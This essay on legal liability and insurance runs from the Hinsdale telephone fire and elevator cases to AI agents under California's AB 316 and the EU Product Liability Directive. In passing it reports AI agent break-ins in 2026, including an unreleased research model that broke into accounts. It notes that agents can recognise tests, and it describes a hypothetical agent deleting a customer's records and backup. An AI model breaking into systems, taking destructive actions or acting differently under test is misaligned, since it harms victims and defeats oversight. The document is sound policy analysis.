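A fire at Illinois Bell's exchange in Hinsdale, outside Chicago, showed how much these limits could excuse. The exchange could handle 3.5 million calls a day. Automatic switching needed no operators, so there was usually nobody in the building to use the hand-held fire extinguishers. The fire alarm was connected to an office in Springfield, but not to the local fire department.

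On 8 May 1988 the alarm registered in Springfield at 3:50 p.m. and continued for nine minutes. Nobody responded to it or to a second alarm at 4:20. At 4:50 a passer-by saw smoke and called the fire department, which arrived within minutes but too late to save the equipment. Much of Chicago's western and southwestern suburbs lost telephone service for about a month. According to a separate opinion in *In re Illinois Bell Switching Station Litigation*, the company had stopped building backup switching systems by the time it opened the exchange.

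A switchboard operator there would probably have smelled smoke. The remote alarm worked but nobody acted on it, as in the AT&T power failure three years later.

Customers sued for their business losses. Justice Heiple (1994), in *In Re Illinois Bell Switching Station Litigation*, held that the tariff limited them to a rebate for the missing service. He also relied on a rule that people usually can't sue for negligence when they have lost only money, without injury or property damage. Heiple wrote that the customers "could well end up owning the telephone company" if everyone could claim their losses from the outage, which had affected perhaps 100 million calls.

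His worry was reasonable, but the result gave Illinois Bell little financial reason to answer its alarms beyond protecting its own exchange and revenue. Regulators therefore had to provide more of that incentive. Illinois already required telephone companies to prepare for fires, and the FCC later required outage reports. A fine, like the one Optus paid in Australia, also makes a company pay without anyone calculating every customer's loss.

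Lawmakers could choose whether to limit liability. As written, the Iowa Legislature's *Mistakes and delays* (2016) makes the owner of a telephone line liable for employees' mistakes and unreasonable delays, regardless of the contract's terms. The provision dates from 1851, when it can only have applied to telegraphs.

### What made liability work

Liability worked best when one owner was in control, the injury was visible, someone could trace the cause, and the defendant could pay. The Manhattan elevator met all four conditions much better than the Hinsdale exchange did.

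| Condition | Rogers's elevator | Hinsdale exchange |
|---|---|---|
| One owner in control | Yes, with Otis responsible for maintenance | Yes, Illinois Bell |
| Visible injury | Two pelvic fractures | Lost business, spread over a large area |
| Traceable cause | A door that had failed before | Alarms that nobody answered, but no easy way to show what each lost call cost |
| Defendant able to pay | Yes | Not if every customer could claim in full |

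Legal rules created some of these conditions. Because the owner's duty was nondelegable, tenants could sue the owner alone, even when several companies had worked on the machine. *Res ipsa loquitur* let a jury decide a case without knowing exactly which part had failed. No similar rule could help a court put a value on 100 million missing calls.

These judgments show who paid, but they are much weaker evidence of whether anyone became more careful. None of them measures how liability or insurance prices affected safety. Insurers that covered elevator owners inspected the elevators, but codes and city inspectors were in place at the same time, so the insurers' effect on safety is hard to isolate.

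Comparing elevator accidents in California and New York after 1901 could show whether the higher duty of care saved lives, if researchers could account for differences in the states' buildings, codes and inspections. The effect might be small, though, because an owner in either state could expect to lose a case about a badly maintained elevator.

The California Public Utilities Commission expected that liability for gross negligence would lead telephone companies to adopt procedures against their worst mistakes, but that full liability for ordinary negligence would improve service little, if at all. This is plausible, because a manager can stop a repair crew from taking a coffee break before dealing with a fire risk, but can't prevent every fault among more than a billion calls a month. If the commission was right, liability improves care most when a company can foresee the harm and has an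 obvious way to prevent it.

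## Liability law and insurance for AI agents

When an AI agent does damage, its maker or owner can argue that the machine made its own decision, an excuse no elevator owner had. California barred that excuse in January 2026. The European Union has gone further, with new rules that make software companies pay for some kinds of harm even if they were careful. The rules cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

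### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, now Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Air Canada had tried a similar defence after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and made the airline pay about C$812. The legislature had no example of the defence succeeding, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), so AB 316 mostly prevents a future problem.

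More importantly, the bill still lets a defendant present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and blame another person or company. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that the bill would exclude such evidence. The California Legislature (2025) amended it that September to make clear that it would not.

That clarification weakened the law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), written in May, quotes a prediction from an earlier analysis that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. The final text lets them offer evidence that it did. A developer can't tell a jury that its agent acted on its own, but because negligence depends on whether a careful person would have foreseen the harm, it can argue that no reasonable developer would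 have predicted what the agent did. When the agent's action is very surprising, the two arguments are nearly the same.

AB 316 also doesn't make anyone vicariously liable for an AI agent in the way that employers are for careless employees, so a Californian harmed by an agent generally still has to show that a person or company was careless. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin have proposed a rule closer to vicarious liability. It would judge an AI program's behaviour by an objective standard of care and hold the people and companies behind the program responsible.

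### Europe's strict liability for software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), replaces one from 1985. The manufacturer of a defective product owes compensation no matter how careful it was. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a customer's computer or in the cloud, though free and open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is a manufacturer even if another company built the model.

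Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Few people could do this for an AI model, so the directive makes it easier:

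- Once a claim looks plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in a form people can understand.
- If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule or obviously malfunctioned, like a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. This is close to the inference that American juries could draw from an elevator accident.
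- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The company may rebut any of these presumptions. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on them. Nobody knows yet what judges will consider excessively difficult.

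Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. That defence fails if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the manufacturer still controlled the software. A developer that can update an agent still controls it. This rule suits AI agents because a new model can suddenly change an agent's behaviour.

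Developers still owe nothing if they prove that even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. Testers keep discovering new ways for agents to misbehave, so developers will probably try this defence often. But the directive's preamble refers to knowledge during the whole period of the manufacturer's control, so proving that the defect was undiscoverable at release may not be enough. Member states can also depart from this defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of member states by the law firm Reed Smith.

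However, the directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, injury, property damage and the loss of data they don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about agents sold under a company's own brand, and reports that JPMorgan leaves the customer to bear losses caused by an AI agent.

Each country has to put the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, but Austria still had no government bill on 4 December, as Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Until a country has put the directive into its own law, an injured person there generally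 can't use it to sue a private company.

Products already on the market stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them. Developers replace their models so often that most agents will probably come under the new rules soon.

### Proposals for separate AI liability laws

The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped people who sued over a company's carelessness, partly by letting courts presume in some cases that the carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output.

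In October 2026 the European Parliament argued about reviving AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members wanted a new law, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right thought the AI Act was enough. The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but the fines don't compensate people who suffered losses.

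The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 support the Socialists' and Greens' position. Jahangir (2026) explains in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the incidents raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before a product is on sale. The Product Liability Directive would have helped little, because it doesn't protect organisations, which were most of the known victims, and doesn't make a manufacturer liable for a product it never put on the market or into service. The second limit would exclude the unreleased Anthropic research model that broke into other people's accounts. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that covers testing and development.

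Two bills introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025 took opposite approaches to AI liability, and Congress passed neither that year. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones in federal court. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers published information about how their models work.

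### An agent deletes a customer's records

Suppose a cloud-storage company buys an AI agent to tidy its servers, and an employee tells it to remove duplicate files. The agent deletes a customer's account and its backup. She loses her family photographs and the invoices for her design business.

| | California | European Union, where the directive is in force |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | Liable if it was careless, for instance in testing. It can argue that the deletion was unforeseeable or that the storage company was at fault. | Liable without proof of carelessness if the agent was defective |
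| Deployer (the storage company) | Liable if it was careless, for instance in letting the agent delete backups. Its contract may limit what it owes. | Liable without proof of carelessness if the agent is part of a product that it sells. If it only uses the agent internally, other national law applies. |
| User (the employee) | The employer normally pays for the employee's carelessness. | Not a manufacturer, so other national law applies |

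In California the customer's lawyer would probably focus on the storage company. A jury doesn't need to understand machine learning to see that tidying files didn't require deleting backups. The company couldn't use the agent's autonomy as a defense, but it could blame the developer, and the developer could blame the company for giving the agent too much access. The court might also treat the deleted files as a purely financial loss, the kind for which Illinois Bell's customers couldn't recover damages after the Hinsdale fire.

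In a country that has adopted the directive, the customer could ask a court to make the developer hand over the agent's log. The developer couldn't reduce what it owed her by blaming the employee, though her own carelessness could count against her. A contract couldn't limit the developer's liability to her, and national law couldn't cap the amount, so no company would have the kind of protection that tariffs gave American telephone companies.

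The customer might still recover very little. The invoices were for work, so the directive doesn't cover them. She could claim the cost of restoring the photographs, and compensation for distress only if her country allows it. If she had copies at home, she might have no loss to claim. A company that lost all its customer records to the same agent would get nothing under the directive and have to rely on its contract or an ordinary negligence claim.

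Suppose the agent had asked the employee to approve the deletion, and the employee had clicked without reading. The developer might argue that this was misuse, but under the directive, foreseeable use includes mistakes people make through lack of concentration. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, so a developer in either place would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a careless click.

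### What insurers exclude and what they offer

Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which most businesses buy to cover injuries and property damage. An insurer can exclude all injury and damage arising from generative AI, exclude only certain resulting harms, such as defamation, or leave the exclusions out. Two businesses with the same agent may therefore have quite different protection.

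W. R. Berkley, another American insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It removes coverage for any claim arising from the actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. Read literally, the exclusion could apply to a lawsuit over an email that an agent helped write.

Verisk's exclusion might not affect the storage company in the example, because standard general liability policies already exclude electronic data from tangible property. It would need cyber insurance or cover for technology errors. Reed Smith advises companies to check those policies against the new European rules.

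Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured AI companies' performance guarantees since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering a policy that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did in Armilla's initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup founded to insure AI agents, combines cover with audits against its own safety standard.

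Insurance of this kind could replace some of the checking that operators did, much as California's elevator insurers once sent their own inspectors. But if a policy is based on an initial assessment, that assessment has to predict the agent's later behaviour well, which is difficult when agents can recognise tests.

The exclusions suggest that insurers can't yet estimate the risk, partly because nobody counts how many tasks agents complete safely. They don't prove that agents are dangerous. Insurers also worry about having to pay many claims at once. In 2025 an executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses from one AI provider's mistake.

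### Testing the four conditions

Elevator liability worked best when one owner controlled the elevator, the injury was visible, someone could trace the cause, and the defendant could pay.

Control of an agent is divided among the developer, who trains the model, the deployer, who chooses its access, and the user, who gives the instructions. European law partly addresses this by letting an injured person claim the full amount from any liable manufacturer, which can then seek a share from the others. But it doesn't cover a deployer that only uses an agent internally. Lawmakers could close that gap by giving deployers a nondelegable duty, like that of New York apartment owners, to answer to outsiders for their agents' mistakes.

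People will usually notice if an AI agent deletes their account, but if it wrongly refuses $10 refunds to thousands of people, the error may go unnoticed. Even those who found out would rarely sue over $10. Group lawsuits, which European law allows, help with the cost of suing, but someone first has to discover the pattern.

The cause can be easier to trace than it was with elevators, because investigators can read an agent's log and re-run the model. The difficulty is getting the evidence. A European court can order a company to disclose what it has, but not a log it has already deleted. The preamble lets courts presume a defect when a product lacks logging that the law requires. Extending logging requirements to every agent that can delete data or spend money would cost little and make both laws work better.

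The ability to pay is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose a developer is worth $10 billion, and each year its agents have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose at most its $10 billion, so its expected cost is only $10 million a year. Suppose the same flaw also causes ten small accidents a year, at $1 million each. The developer then expects to pay $20 million a year, so it has no financial reason to spend $30 million on a fix, even though the fix would prevent $110 million in expected harm.

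Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell. Strict liability doesn't solve it, because a bankrupt company can't pay even if victims don't have to prove carelessness. The European directive lets countries set up compensation funds for victims of insolvent companies. A fund helps victims but doesn't make developers more careful unless developers pay into it according to their risk.

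### The case for relying on liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil has made perhaps the strongest case for using liability against the largest risks from AI. A regulator has to know which precautions work before it can write a safety rule, while a court only has to decide who should pay after something goes wrong. Developers know more about their models than any regulator does, and expecting to pay for harm gives them a reason to use that knowledge. Liability is most attractive where nobody can write a good safety code, as when an agent misinterprets a user's request.

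Weil argues that courts should treat developing the most dangerous AI systems like blasting with explosives, for which American law already imposes strict liability. He also proposes compulsory insurance and punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) to deal with harms too large for any company to pay for.

Punitive damages would make developers pay for the disaster in advance, when smaller accidents reveal the same danger. In the example above, the developer's expected payments are $90 million a year less than the expected harm. If a court added $9 million to the damages for each of the ten small accidents, it would close that gap and make the $30 million fix well worth buying.

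If the flaw in that example caused only one small accident a year, the court would have to add $90 million to a $1 million claim. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages far above nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour. Weil accepts that the law would have to change, and a legislature might make larger awards easier to defend.

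The damages depend directly on the chance of disaster, and nobody can tell a jury whether that is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Even METR could offer only a best guess about the risk from Anthropic's models. A supporter of these damages can reply that ordinary damages already rest on an estimate, which is zero for the uncompensated part of the disaster. That is fair, but it's a better argument for a fixed surcharge set by a legislature than for letting each jury choose its own number.

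Compulsory insurance would move the estimate to specialists and force a developer to arrange payment before releasing a model. If no insurer would cover the model at a price the developer could afford, the developer couldn't release it. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers are generally good at this kind of regulation, because insurers often lack the information or the incentive to make customers safer. The exclusions for generative AI fit their argument, since an insurer that can refuse to cover a risk doesn't have to learn how to reduce it.

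The usual reply is to start with limited cover. American law has required nuclear power companies to buy private insurance since 1957, and now also makes them contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. But total liability is capped, so the largest losses could still fall on the public. A similar scheme for AI would make developers pay for each other's failures, which might encourage them to watch one another. It would also leave the worst disasters only partly insured, and those are the main reason for Weil's proposal.

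Strict liability could discourage useful work too. A developer would pay for the harm its agents did but wouldn't collect all the benefits, such as those from a cheaper medicine that another company discovers using the developer's model. Governments can reward those benefits separately, for example through research grants, but the rewards might not be proportional to the benefits.

Heavy damages for small accidents also give a developer a reason not to look for them. Anthropic found a break-in from January by searching its own records, and then reported it publicly. If each such discovery could lead to a punitive award many times larger than the damage, the company's lawyers might want it to search less. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by requiring developers to keep logs and report serious incidents, and by setting lower damages for developers that come forward early and much higher damages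 for those that hide what they find.
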